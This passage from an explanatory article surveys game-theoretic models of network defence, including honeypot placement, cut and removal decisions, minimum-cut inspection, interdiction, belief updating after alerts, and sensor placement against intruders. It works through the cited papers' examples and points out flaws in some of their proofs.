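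Sayed, Anwar and colleagues (2023) use a method they call Q-minimax in *Honeypot Allocation for Cyber Deception in Dynamic Tactical Networks*, which models a military network whose machines move around. The state is the current set of connections, which changes when a machine goes out of range. The attacker picks a path to a target, and the defender places a limited number of honeypots (decoys) on the edges, each at a cost. In their example network of seven nodes, three paths lead to one of the targets, but two nodes are likely to leave, after which only two paths remain. A defender who anticipates this can avoid the cost of decoys that will soon need moving. Sayed and colleagues found that the computed placement did even better against an attacker who didn't anticipate the changes. They specify the transition probabilities themselves, so in their case the method doesn't have to learn how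 the network behaves.

### How hard the games are to solve

The number of rounds in Shapley's iteration grows quickly as the discount factor approaches 1. These are the rounds needed to guarantee that the error shrinks by a factor of 1,000:

| Discount factor | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 31 | 688 | 69,075 |

An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Shapley's iteration is not polynomial-time. For example, changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds two digits to the input but multiplies the number of rounds by 100.

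In games with simultaneous moves, the exact value may be irrational. The value of the two-server game, for example, is 25(9 − √17)/16, although every number in its description is a simple decimal. Researchers therefore look for fast ways to approximate the values. As of April 2026, the best existing method for Shapley's games cited in *Faster Approximate Fixed Points of ℓ∞-Contractions* (2026) had a running time with an exponent of n/3, where n is the number of states in the game. Soleymani and Farina report that Feodorov and Haslebacher then reduced the exponent to about √n × log n for contractions in general. In October, Soleymani and Farina reduced it to about (log n)², which makes the running time quasipolynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential.

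Their algorithm keeps a range for the value of each state. In every round it cuts an eighth off one end of each range without removing the true value. About 52 rounds shrink the ranges by a factor of 1,000, however close to 1 the discount factor is. Deciding which end is safe to cut is the difficult part. To do this, the algorithm repeatedly solves smaller problems with at most half as many states and takes majority votes among the answers. A small number of guesses does not guarantee a short calculation. The method in Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points*, tests a number of guesses roughly proportional to the number of states, but the exponent of its running time is also proportional to the number of states.

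When Soleymani and Farina wrote, it was still unknown whether games with simultaneous moves could be solved approximately in polynomial time. Games in which the players take turns and see each other's moves are easier, because neither player has to randomise. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists quasipolynomial algorithms for such games, produced by an unreleased OpenAI model, among its results of early October. By 28 November, Kalai had reported a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (2026). This algorithm applies when the attacker can see the defender's blocks before moving, but not when the defender chooses them in secret.

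A related paper from the same month, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026), gives an exact method for solving turn-based games. The number of operations it needs has an exponent that grows in proportion to 2ᵏ, where k is the number of positions at which chance decides what happens next. The method suits a game like the power company's, where the players' choices fully determine the outcome. It is of little use for a network where every attempted exploit may fail, because with only ten chance positions 2ᵏ is already 1,024.

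General-sum games are even harder to solve. Even when the game is a single table that gives each player a separate payoff, finding one Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. No known method solves these problems in polynomial time.

For a real network, the number of states is usually a bigger obstacle than the discount factor. With 20 machines that are each either safe or compromised, one round of Shapley's iteration solves over a million tables, one for each state, and each further machine doubles that number. Ignoring constant factors, Soleymani and Farina's exponent for such a game is about 400, which is far below the roughly 20,000 of Feodorov and Haslebacher's method but still far too large for a computer to finish in the worst case. Even a polynomial-time algorithm would have to read a description of the game that doubles in length with every machine. Double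 oracle methods, which add moves to the tables only as they become useful, help with long lists of moves but don't reduce the number of states.

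## When should the defender cut a path, and when remove a node?

In the two-server game, the defender could block only one edge at a time, for one step. In a real network, the defender could also take host A offline. The attacker could then reach neither server, but nobody else could use the host either.

### What the two moves change

A path cut blocks one edge. The machines at both ends stay online and keep every service that doesn't need the connection. An intruder keeps control of any machine they already hold. Node removal takes a machine offline, along with all its edges and services. Patching and restoring a machine can look similar to these actions but change the network in other ways.

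| Move | The graph | An intruder on the machine | Lost service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path cut | loses one edge | stays, but can't use that edge | whatever used the connection |
| Node removal | loses the node and all its edges | has no use of it while it is offline | everything the machine provided |
| Patching | keeps its shape, but an exploit works less often | stays | usually a short restart |
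| Restoring | loses the node, then regains it clean | loses control, but may return | everything, until the machine is back |

The differences depend partly on what an edge represents. If each edge represents an exploit, a perfect patch deletes an edge, as cutting a path does, but users keep their connection.

The moves also differ in how long they last. In *Towards High-Resolution Multi-Stage Security Games*, Laszka, Koutsoukos and Vorobeychik (2019) distinguish isolation, which permanently removes links before any attack, from islanding, which cuts them only once the defender suspects an intrusion. Isolation is a burden every day, even if nobody attacks, because staff may have to carry data between machines on removable drives, for example. Islanding avoids that burden, and it can be less drastic than a shutdown. A power plant controller may be able to keep running its part of the plant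 without its network links, whereas turning it off could be prohibitively expensive. But islanding only contains the intruder, and the defender still has to restore the machine to remove them.

### When removing the host is worth the cost

Suppose the defender in the two-server game can remove host A at a cost of K points, and that this ends the threat. The table of expected damage gains a column:

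| | Block A–B | Block A–C | Remove A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker tries B | 0.8v | 5 + 0.4v | K |
| Attacker tries C | 10 + 0.4v | 0.8v | K |

The defender loses K by removing A, whatever the attacker does. Sometimes removing A and sometimes blocking would only average this loss with the loss from blocking, so the defender does better to always choose the option with the smaller loss.

The loss from blocking depends on v, which now depends on whether the defender will remove A later. If K is 7 and the defender blocks for one step before removing A, v is 7 and the table gives an expected loss of 7.29, so removing A immediately is better. If K is 9, the same calculation gives 8.35, so waiting a step is better. Each further step of waiting lowers the expected loss towards 7.62, the value of the game without removal.

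The defender should remove A at once if K is below 7.62 and never if K is above it, because each round of Shapley's iteration moves any guess closer to 7.62. A guess that starts at a K below 7.62 rises, so delay makes the loss bigger, while a guess that starts above 7.62 falls. At exactly 7.62, both choices are equally good.

K depends on how long the host stays offline. If the company loses 2 points of service per step, the total loss after discounting is 7.38 points for six steps offline and 7.90 for seven. The defender should therefore remove the host if rebuilding it takes six steps, but keep blocking if it takes seven.

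This assumes that the intruder is gone when the host returns. If the intruder always gets back in immediately, removal only postpones the same game. Postponing a loss of 7.62 points by one step reduces it by 20%, or 1.52 points, so removal is worthwhile only if each step offline loses the defender less than that. At 2 points per step, removal is not worthwhile even for one step.

### What changes if cuts are permanent

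Blocking has a high expected loss in this game partly because every block expires. If each cut were permanent and carried no penalty, the defender would cut one edge in the first step and the other in the second, leaving the attacker only one step in which an attempt could succeed. The expected loss would then be 3.33 points, as in the one-step game, and the defender should remove A only if K is below 3.33. A K of 5 therefore justifies removing A when blocks expire, but not when cuts are permanent.

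However, permanent cuts usually reduce service. If each cut loses 2 points of service, the expected total loss is 6.48 points, so removing the node is better only if it loses less than that. If each cut loses about 2.7 points, the defender does no better than with temporary blocks that lose no service.

The discount factor affects the threshold much more for temporary blocks than for permanent cuts. As it approaches 1, the threshold for temporary blocks rises from 7.62 towards 10, because the attacker eventually gets into a server and the defender gains little by delaying the loss. With free permanent cuts, the threshold stays at 3.33 because the attack ends after one step.

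### The cheapest way to separate the attacker from the target

With only two edges, the defender can compare all the options by hand. In a larger network, a minimum cut is a set of edges that separates the attacker from the target and has the smallest total weight of any set that does so.

Suppose an attacker controls three workstations. Each has an edge to a file server, F, which has an edge to each of three databases. The defender loses 3 points for each edge it cuts and 7 for removing F, and it must keep the workstations and databases online. Cutting all three edges into F, or all three out of it, would lose 9 points, so the defender loses fewer points by removing F. If there were only one database, the defender would do better to cut the single edge from F to it, which loses only 3 points.

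| Network | Edge cuts only | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Three databases behind F | 9 | remove F, for 7 |
| One database behind F | 3 | cut the edge from F to the database, for 3 |
| Three databases, one also linked directly to a workstation | 12 | remove F and cut the direct edge, for 10 |

The costs in this example include staff time, and closing many connections one by one can take longer than shutting down one server. If the costs covered only lost service, cutting all of F's edges could never cost more than removing F, because removing F would lose the same services.

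The analyst can compare cutting edges with removing nodes in a single calculation by splitting each node in two. F becomes F-in, where all its incoming edges end, and F-out, where all its outgoing edges begin. A new edge joins the two halves and costs 7 points to cut. Cutting this edge has the same effect as removing F, since nothing can then pass through the server. If a node must stay online, the analyst makes the cost of cutting its joining edge infinite.

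To find the minimum cut, we can treat each edge as a pipe whose capacity is the cost of cutting it. In the first network, at most 7 units can flow from the workstations to the databases, because everything has to pass through the joining edge. Any plan that separates the two sides has to stop this flow, so it must close pipes with a total capacity of at least 7. The largest possible flow always equals the cost of the minimum cut, so an algorithm that finds one also finds the other. Such algorithms run in time polynomial in the number of nodes and edges, so they can handle networks far too large for Shapley's iteration.

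The minimum cut gives the complete separation with the lowest total cost but, unlike the game, doesn't weigh that cost against the damage prevented. If the attacker were expected to do only 5 points of damage in the first network, making a cut with a cost of 7 would be a mistake. The calculation also adds up the costs of individual cuts, so it overstates the total if several edges carry the same service.

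### A game in which the cut shows where to inspect

Minimum cuts also appear in a stochastic game about advanced persistent threats, intrusions in which a skilled attacker stays hidden for a long time. In *Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats*, Moothedath, Sahabandu and colleagues (2020) model a defender whose software tags data from suspicious sources and follows it through the system. The defender can run a security analysis on a tagged flow at any node except an entry point. In this game a cut is a set of nodes at which to inspect flows. The defender doesn't sever links or take anything offline, and a flow that passes inspection continues.

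The graph's nodes are running programs, files and other objects, and its edges show how information moves between them. Of the W tagged flows, one belongs to the attacker, who wants it to reach a target node, and the others come from ordinary use.

- The state records where every flow is and whose turn it is. With N nodes, the number of states grows like Nᵂ.
- On the defender's turn, the defender inspects one flow or none.
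- On the attacker's turn, the attacker moves the malicious flow to a neighbouring node or gives up. The ordinary flows move at random, with probabilities that the defender knows from normal operation.
- Both players see where the flows are, but only the attacker knows which one is malicious. The attacker doesn't know where the defender will inspect.
- An inspection misses the malicious flow with probability FN and wrongly flags an ordinary flow with probability FP.

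The game ends when the malicious flow reaches a target, the defender flags a flow, or every flow has stopped. Flagging an ordinary flow counts as a success for the attacker, because the real attack goes undetected. The malicious flow never visits a node twice, so the game lasts at most 2(N − 1) steps. The defender gains by catching the attacker and loses if the attack succeeds. Inspections also lower the defender's payoff without raising the attacker's, so the game is not zero-sum.

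To find the best places to inspect, Moothedath and colleagues split each node in two and join the halves with an edge whose capacity equals the cost of inspecting that node. All other edges have infinite capacity, so a minimum cut consists only of nodes. They prove that in every Nash equilibrium the defender inspects at the nodes of a minimum cut, and each route the attacker uses passes through exactly one of them. The defender inspects each of these nodes with the same probability, θ = 1/min(W, r), where W is the number of flows and r is the number of nodes in the cut. With three flows and two nodes, θ is 1/2, because flows may be at both nodes at once and the defender can inspect only one.

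The proof has six steps:

1. The game has a limited length, and an earlier theorem guarantees that such games have an equilibrium.
2. Suppose the defender inspects only at the nodes of a minimum cut. Each of these nodes lies on some route that avoids the others, since otherwise the defender could leave it out and save its cost. The attacker therefore never has to pass two checkpoints, and the best response is to pass only one.
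3. Suppose that the chance of detection is the same on every route, and so is the chance of a false alarm. The proof argues that a second checkpoint on a route then only adds cost, so the defender's best response has one checkpoint per route.
4. The cheapest set of nodes that puts a checkpoint on every route is a minimum cut.
5. At equilibrium these chances have to be equal, because the attacker would otherwise switch to a more favourable route.
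6. With one checkpoint per route, equal chances of detection mean equal inspection probabilities. The defender does best with the highest probability that is always feasible, which is θ.

### The test on attack data

The test used system logs from an exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which a red team used stolen credentials to copy sensitive files. The resulting graph had 299 nodes and 6,398 edges. Moothedath and colleagues reduced it to a 17-node graph containing every route from two entry points, a command shell and a remote-login service, to the file that lists the system's user accounts. The two nodes in the minimum cut were sudo, a program that runs commands with an administrator's rights, and a database file belonging to ConsoleKit, which tracks login sessions.

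They then simulated attacks on this graph, picking one of 13 routes at random in each of 1,000 trials. The winner of each trial gained 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000, and the defender also paid for inspections. These are the average payoffs when inspections make no errors:

| Where the defender inspects | Defender | Attacker | Cost of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cut | −19 | 12 | 7 |
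| Another cut | −446 | 84 | 362 |
| Nodes that don't form a cut | −1,751 | 306 | 1,445 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because the payoffs would add up to zero without inspection costs. It shows that most of the minimum cut's advantage came from inspecting quiet nodes, where inspection costs less. The defender caught about 49% of attacks at the minimum cut and 46% at the other cut, but the costs differed fifty-fold.

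In another test, Moothedath and colleagues lowered the probability of inspection at the minimum cut, θ, from 0.5 to 0.4 and then 0.2. The defender's payoff fell from −19 to −224 and −637. This was bound to happen, because with accurate inspections the attacker's expected payoff is 1,000 × (1 − 2θ), which gives 0, 200 and 600 points, compared with 12, 218 and 634 in the simulation. Only the graph came from a real attack, and the simulated attacker chose routes at random without responding to the defence, so these trials provide little evidence of how the strategy would do against a live opponent.

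The most informative test followed the route that the red team took. Each inspection missed the attack 20% of the time, and there was only one tagged flow, so θ was 1. The minimum-cut strategy inspected the flow once, at sudo. Rules of thumb, such as checking programs that read password files, inspected it there and at two earlier nodes. As the model's inspection cost rose, the minimum cut overtook the rules. If the three inspections miss independently, the rules catch 99.2% of attacks and the minimum cut catches 80%. The two strategies then break even when the cost parameter, which multiplies the share of all flows that pass through a node, is about 2.3.

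This result contradicts the theorem. If inspections are cheap and sometimes fail, the defender gains by adding checkpoints on the same route, so inspecting only at a minimum cut is not a best response. The error is in step 3, which assumes that adding a checkpoint doesn't change the chance of detection, although a second inspection can catch what the first missed.

The proof also omits the attacker's option to give up. In a game with one flow, with the same 20% miss rate and stakes of 1,000 points, an attacker who faces certain inspection expects to lose 600 points by continuing and nothing by stopping. The attacker should therefore stop, but then the defender has no reason to spend points on inspections, so the two strategies are not an equilibrium.

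A minimum cut still covers every route with the least total inspection effort, so it is a sensible starting point for a defender who can inspect each route once. It is less suitable for attacks that must reach several intermediate targets in order. In the thesis *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Detecting Advanced Persistent Threats*, Sahabandu (2023) obtains a Nash equilibrium from a minimum cut only for single-stage attacks. For attacks with several stages, Sahabandu computes a correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may be linked.

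### Committing once to a set of cuts

In a network interdiction problem, the defender chooses once which edges to block, and the attacker then picks a route knowing that choice. Researchers used early versions during the Vietnam War to decide how a limited number of aircraft could best disrupt enemy supply lines. Ertem (2014), in *A Stochastic Network-Interdiction Model for Cyber Security*, applies the idea to attack graphs. The defender solves

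minₓ max_y E[F(x, y, ξ)], with total cost Σ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ ≤ B

Here x lists the edges that the defender protects, cᵢⱼ is the cost of protecting the edge from i to j, and B is the budget. y is the attacker's first route, ξ records which edges would be passable, and F is the attacker's chance of getting through. Protecting an edge lowers the attacker's chance of crossing it, possibly to zero.

Most earlier interdiction models gave the attacker a single attempt. Ertem argues that this is unrealistic for computer networks, because an attacker who is safe in another country can easily try again. Ertem's model allows two or three attempts. After a failure, the attacker knows which edge was impassable and can start again from any node already reached. The defender can't change anything between attempts.

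Time to explore helps this attacker considerably. In one comparison, Ertem let the attacker use the first attempt to test any edges, even if they didn't form a complete route. The attacker's chance of success rose by an average of 3.6% with enough resources to test five edges, the length of one route, and by 40% with enough to test fifteen. A third attempt could also raise the chance of success by more than half when individual steps were unlikely to work. Ertem considers that finding not very reliable, because the computer could handle only 40 random scenarios in the three-attempt model.

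In these results, how well a fixed defence worked depended heavily on how many routes the attacker had. Blocking an edge on one of several equally good routes achieved nothing, because the attacker took another. Ertem raised the number of blocked edges until the attacker could no longer reach the target. In a star-shaped network, this took three edges when each machine had one vulnerability and twelve when each had two.

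### When it pays to adapt

In the two-server game, a defender who always blocks the same edge can expect to lose 8.33 points at best. Choosing again at every step reduces the expected loss to 7.62, or by only about 9%. The attacker never leaves host A before the game ends, so the defender learns nothing along the way and gains only by being unpredictable.

Adapting helps the defender much more when the attacker's movements reveal which edge to block. Suppose an intruder can move to either of two hosts, L and R, each with its own edge to a database worth 10 points. The intruder has time for one attempt on a database, which succeeds half the time if the edge is open. Each cut loses the defender 1 point of service.

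| Defence | Loss if there is an attack | Loss if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Cut one edge in advance | 6 | 1 |
| Cut both edges in advance | 2 | 2 |
| Wait, then cut the edge in front of the intruder | 1 if the defender sees the move, 5 if not | 0 |

Cutting one edge in advance is the worst plan in an attack, because the intruder takes the other edge. If an attack is certain and the defender sees the intruder's move with probability s, waiting has an expected loss of 5 − 4s. This is lower than the 2-point loss from cutting both edges only if s is above 0.75. But if the chance of an attack is only 10%, waiting loses half a point on average even if the defender never sees the intruder, while cutting both edges early still loses 2 points whether or not anyone attacks.

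The comparison changes if both hosts reach the databases through one shared edge. The defender loses 1 point by cutting that edge in advance but stops every attack, so a defender who expects an attack can't do better by waiting. Ertem similarly notes that, among the edges on the attacker's best route, it can be better to block one that the second-best route also uses, since this eliminates both routes.

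In the equilibrium of the inspection game, the defender also loses some of the benefit of adapting. With three flows and two checkpoints, the defender inspects a flow at a checkpoint only half the time, even when no other flow is at either checkpoint. If inspections are accurate and use few resources, the defender would catch more attacks by always inspecting a lone flow.

A defender can also combine the two approaches by committing in advance to a plan of reactions, such as cutting L's edge whenever an intruder reaches L. If the attacker knows the plan and responds to it, this is a stochastic Stackelberg game. Laszka and colleagues point out that such games are much harder to solve, partly because the best plan may depend on more than the current state. Another difficulty is that a defender who can cut any combination of 20 edges has over a million options at every step, while an interdiction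 problem requires the choice only once.

Adapting therefore helps most when attacks are rare, routes diverge and the defender can see the intruder in time to act. A fixed cut is better when an attack is likely and all routes share an edge that the defender can cut with little loss, or when the defender usually notices intruders too late. False alarms also favour fixed cuts, because a defender who reacts to them interrupts a service needlessly. A defender who can't see the intruder at all may have to strike at random points along the possible routes, as in the game Cut-the-Rope.

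## What changes when the defender cannot see where the attacker is?

In Shapley's stochastic games, both players see the state at every step. A real defender instead sees alerts, log entries and unusual traffic, any of which may have an innocent cause. A partially observable stochastic game models this by adding a set of signals, called observations, and the probability of each observation in each state. After every step, at least one player receives an observation instead of seeing the state.

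A defender who cannot see where the attacker is relies on a belief, which is a probability for each state, given everything the defender has done and observed. The defender can't follow an instruction such as "if the attacker holds the workstation, block its edge to the database".

### Updating a belief after an alert

Suppose a defender thinks there is an 80% chance that nobody has broken in, a 10% chance that an intruder is on a workstation and a 10% chance that the intruder is on the file server. The file server's detector then raises an alert. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) assumes that an intruder's activity sets off the detector with probability p and that ordinary use independently does so with probability q. The chance of an alert is then p + q − pq if the intruder is on the file server and q if not. With p = 0.5 and q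 = 0.2, these chances are 0.6 and 0.2.

Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of an alert in that state, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

| State | Before | Chance of alert | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody inside | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 66.7% |
| Intruder on workstation | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 8.3% |
| Intruder on file server | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 25.0% |
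| Total | 1.00 | | 0.24 | 100% |

The alert raises the probability that the intruder is on the file server from 10% to 25%, but a false alarm is still the most likely explanation. A second alert would raise it to 50%. The absence of an alert is also evidence, and would have lowered the probability from 10% to about 5%.

The defender must also allow for the attacker having moved since the last observation. The full update is

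new b(s′) = P(o | s′) × Σₛ b(s) P(s′ | s) ÷ total

where b(s) is the old belief, o is the observation and P(s′ | s) is the chance of moving from s to s′, averaged over the attacker's mixed strategy. If an intruder on the workstation moves to the file server half the time, the probabilities before the alert shift from 10% and 10% to 5% and 15%. The alert then raises the file server's figure to 35% instead of 25%. The right belief therefore depends on the attacker's strategy, and the attacker's best strategy depends in turn on how the defender reacts to beliefs.

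### Why many models make only the defender uncertain

If neither player sees the state, each has to form a belief about the other's belief. The defender would have to estimate whether the attacker thinks an alert has revealed the intrusion, the attacker would have to estimate that estimate, and so on without end. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* avoids this with a one-sided game. The attacker sees the state and everything the defender has seen and done, so the attacker can work out the defender's belief exactly and is uncertain only about the defender's current move.

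Shapley's iteration still works in principle, but it must now compute a value for every belief instead of every state, and there are infinitely many beliefs. The values do have a simple shape. Suppose a defender must decide once whether to block a network's gateway. Blocking it needlessly loses 10 points, and so does leaving an intrusion alone. If b is the probability of an intrusion, the expected loss is 10(1 − b) for blocking and 10b for waiting. Both are straight lines as functions of b, and the defender chooses whichever is lower. The resulting expected loss is highest, at 5 points, when b is 0.5, and falls to zero when the defender is certain either way.

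In longer games, too, the expected result of any fixed defence plan is a straight-line function of the belief, so a solver can approximate the value with a limited number of lines. The standard method, heuristic search value iteration, keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value. It simulates games from the starting belief, directs them towards beliefs where the bounds are far apart, and tightens the bounds there. It stops once the bounds at the starting belief are close enough.

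The length of the belief is a harder problem, as it runs to over a million probabilities for 20 machines.

### A honeypot on one edge

The lateral movement game in *Compact Representation* takes place on a graph without loops. The attacker starts at node 1 and tries to reach the last node. At each step, the attacker picks a complete path from any infected node to this target, while the defender places a honeypot on one edge.

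If the path avoids the honeypot, the attacker reaches the target and the game ends. If the path crosses it, the defender detects the attacker, who pays a penalty and stops at the far end of that edge. The attacker keeps every node reached so far and picks a new path, and the defender can move the honeypot. In the experiments, an edge from node i to node j costs the attacker j − i points normally and j(j − i) points with the honeypot on it. The edge from node 3 to node 5, for instance, costs 2 points or 10. The defender can never keep the attacker out for good and tries only to make the total cost as high as possible. (The paper's formal definition gives the defender minus this cost, but its equations use plus.)

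The defender can remain uncertain even after detecting the attacker. Suppose the honeypot catches the attacker on the edge from node 3 to node 4. The defender now knows that both nodes are infected, but not whether the attacker reached node 3 directly from node 1 or through node 2. If node 2 is infected, it may give the attacker another route to the target.

A network with n nodes has up to 2ⁿ⁻² + 1 states, which is 513 for 11 nodes and 32,769 for 17. The compact method replaces the full belief with the probability that each node is infected, so it keeps only one number per node. It also simplifies the attacker's strategy to one probability for each path, instead of one for each path in each state.

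The compact method discards information about which infections go together. Suppose nodes 2 and 3 are each infected with probability 0.5. This could mean that exactly one of them is infected, or that there is an even chance of both or neither being infected. If the attacker loses 4 points by reaching the target from either node and 10 points by reaching it from elsewhere, the expected loss is 4 in the first case and 7 in the second. The compact method lets the attacker choose the case with the smaller loss, so it returns 4. The paper proves that the computed value is never higher than the true one, so the defender can rely on it as a minimum.

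The tests used random graphs in which each possible edge was present with probability 0.5, plus a chain linking each node to the next. The older solver, which tracks the full belief, ran out of memory on half of the 11-node graphs. The compact solver handled graphs of up to 17 nodes with less than 1 GB of memory, though the older solver was sometimes faster on the smallest graphs. On 100 graphs of each size from 5 to 10 nodes, the compact solver's solution was never more than 1% worse than the older solver's. This comparison wasn't possible on the larger graphs because it requires the older solver's answer. Seventeen nodes is about the size of a small office network, and networks of thousands of machines need other methods.

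### Deciding when to intervene

Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping*, make the state much smaller. It records only whether an intrusion is under way, not where the intruder is. The attacker decides when to start the intrusion and when to break it off. The defender has seven actions, to be used in a fixed order:

- revoke users' certificates and recover accounts the attacker may have taken over
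- block suspicious internet addresses
- drop traffic that triggers alerts, in four stages from the lowest priority to the highest
- block the gateway, which ends any intrusion but also cuts off every client

At each step, the defender sees a count of alerts weighted by priority and decides whether to take the next action or wait. Each action raises the chance per step that the intrusion fails. The defender loses points for each step it waits during an intrusion and for acting when there is no intrusion. The penalty for a needless action is divided by the number of actions left, so the penalty for the first is one-seventh of the penalty for the last. The game is zero-sum and one-sided, and the attacker sees all the alerts too.

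Hammar and Stadler prove that, against any given attacker strategy, the defender has a best response in which it takes the next action if the probability of an intrusion is at or above a threshold. The thresholds never fall from one action to the next, so blocking the gateway requires at least as much evidence as any earlier action.

To see why, consider a single decision in which the defender loses 10 points by leaving an intrusion alone and c points by acting needlessly. If the total probability of an intrusion is b, acting is better when 10b > c(1 − b), or b > c/(10 + c). The threshold is 29% for a mild action with c = 4 and 50% for a drastic one with c = 10. In the office example, b is 20% before the first alert, 33% after it and 56% after the second, so the defender should take the mild action after one alert and the drastic one after two.

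The proof requires that a higher alert count is always stronger evidence of an intrusion. To check this, Hammar and Stadler measured alerts over 23,000 steps of 30 seconds each and fitted one distribution for normal operation and another for intrusions. They made about 72 million comparisons between the two distributions, and nearly all satisfied the condition.

The attacker's best response also has thresholds if the defender becomes more likely to act as the belief rises and always acts when certain. The attacker does best to start an intrusion only while the defender is unlikely to act, and to stop it once the defender is likely enough to act.

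These results make learning much easier. A strategy needs only seven numbers for the defender and 14 for the attacker, where a general method would train a neural network. The learning method, threshold fictitious self-play, repeats three steps:

1. The defender learns a best response to the attacker's current strategy.
2. The attacker learns a best response to the defender's current strategy.
3. Each player switches to a random mix of all the best responses learned so far.

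To learn a best response, the program shifts all the thresholds slightly in random directions and simulates one game with those shifts and another with the opposite shifts. It then moves the thresholds towards whichever version did better. This works only if small shifts have gradual effects, so *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) replaces each sharp threshold with a steep curve. With a threshold of 50%, the defender acts with probability 0.02 at a belief of 45% and 0.98 at 55%.

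For the 2022 tests, Hammar and Stadler built a working copy of a company network with 31 components, such as servers and a gateway, and simulated clients who used its services. During an intrusion, the attacker ran one of 25 commands at random in each step, including network scans, password guessing and known exploits. One training run of 500 rounds took about five hours. After each round, they played 500 games in simulation and five on the copied network.

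The learned defender was compared with two fixed rules, one that acted on any alert and one that acted whenever the intrusion prevention software had dropped 100 packets. Both rules did worse as the attacker learned, while the learned defender improved. By the end, the attacker's and defender's learned strategies were close to a Nash equilibrium. Performance on the copied network was almost the same as in simulation.

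In the calculated values, the defender is worst off when it believes the chance of an intrusion is about 25%. If the defender is certain of an intrusion, the attacker's best move is to leave at once, and the expected loss is zero.

The simulation matches the copied network well partly because the simulated alerts came from measurements on that network. The attacker could adapt only the timing of an intrusion, since its commands were random. Hammar and Stadler acknowledge that the model covers when to act but not which action to choose. The defender therefore can't use it to decide which edge to cut or which node to remove.

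### Inspecting a network without any alerts

The defender has even less information in Cut-the-Rope. *Game-theoretic APT defense* (Rass, König and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker is already inside the network, undetected, and that the defender never learns whether an inspection worked. The defender therefore treats every node except the target as an equally likely location for the attacker.

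To plan for all of these locations, the defender imagines a copy of the attacker at each one. The attacker chooses among the paths to the target, and the copies on a path move along it while the defender is away. The defender then inspects one node, which might mean removing malware or changing passwords. An inspection on the path blocks the copies that started before that node and sends them back to an earlier point. Copies on other paths or already past the node are unaffected.

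The attacker's payoff is the probability of reaching the target in one round, the period between inspections. The game is a single zero-sum table, with the attacker's possible paths as rows and the defender's possible nodes as columns. An analyst can solve it with one linear program, without modelling beliefs that change over time.

How far the attacker gets depends on the timing. Suppose the attacker takes λ steps per day on average, and the defender returns at random, λ_D times per day on average. The attacker then has time for at least n steps with probability

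(λ / (λ + λ_D))ⁿ

If the attacker takes two steps a day on average and the defender returns once a day on average, the attacker has a 44% chance of completing at least two steps before the defender returns and a 13% chance of completing at least five. Rass and colleagues also give formulas for inspections at fixed intervals and for exploits that may fail.

Their payoffs are lower than these probabilities suggest because their formula leaves out the cases in which the attacker has time for more steps than the path contains. In those cases the attacker would reach the target early, so the formula understates the chance of reaching it. For a two-step path, it gives 21% instead of 44%.

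In one example, Rass and colleagues use an attack graph from Singhal and Ou, in which the target is a database server. A defender who can inspect any node should always choose the same one. If the defender can inspect only certain file-transfer connections, the best strategy is to check one node 55% of the time and another 45%. The attacker then has a 12.4% chance of reaching the server each round. If that chance stayed the same, the attacker would have a 73% chance of getting there within ten rounds, so even the best inspections mainly delay the attacker.

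Rass and colleagues also tested the game on attack graphs of two industrial robots. The computed strategy did considerably better than inspecting nodes at random. It concentrated inspections on nodes close to the target, because an attacker whose location is unknown may already be past the outer defences. How often the defender returned had little effect on which nodes were worth inspecting.

### Three kinds of attacker knowledge

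The attacker in Cut-the-Rope commits to a path without knowing the defence. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, let the attacker scout first and then choose the next step at every node. The defender places a fixed number of sensors, which always detect an attacker who passes. Kouam and Rass compare three assumptions:

- The attacker knows exactly where the sensors are and goes around them if possible.
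- The attacker knows nothing, and assumes that each node is equally likely to have a sensor.
- The attacker has a belief about the sensors, which the defender has influenced by letting selected information leak. The defender knows how likely each belief is, but not which one the attacker holds.

In the third case, the defender draws many beliefs at random, finds the attacker's best route for each, and chooses the placement that gives the attacker the lowest average chance of success. For any one placement, 738 draws are enough to estimate that average to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

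Their example network has two short routes to the target, one through node B and one through node C, and each works 80% of the time if unguarded. A longer route through D and E works 35% of the time. The defender has one sensor. The table gives the attacker's chance of success, assuming that an attacker who knows nothing tosses a coin to choose between the short routes.

| Sensor on | Attacker knows where it is | Attacker knows nothing | Attacker wrongly or rightly expects it on B |
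|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| C | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| D or E | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A defender who can make the attacker suspect that B is guarded should therefore guard C. The paper has the attacker take the route that seems better guarded, which must be a mistake. The trick fails against an attacker who recognises it, but the defender is no worse off for trying it here, because a fully informed attacker succeeds 80% of the time whichever placement the defender chooses.

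Kouam and Rass consider only fixed placements because, they argue, organisations find random ones hard to carry out. This restriction hurts the defender if the attacker can learn the defender's habits but not the current placement. The defender would limit such an attacker to 40% by choosing between B and C with equal probability.

They tested the three assumptions on attack graphs of two robots and a deliberately vulnerable web application. The attacker took two steps for each visit by the defender.

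The graph of MARA, a robotic arm, has nine nodes. The best placements were again close to the targets and clearly outperformed random placements and those based on the shortest path.

The graph for the MiR100, a mobile warehouse robot, has 16 nodes and 24 edges, and many attacks have to pass through the same node. All three assumptions led to the same placements. With five sensors, the attacker succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the defender assumed the attacker would take the shortest path. With one sensor, the shortest-path rule gave the same node as the full calculation.

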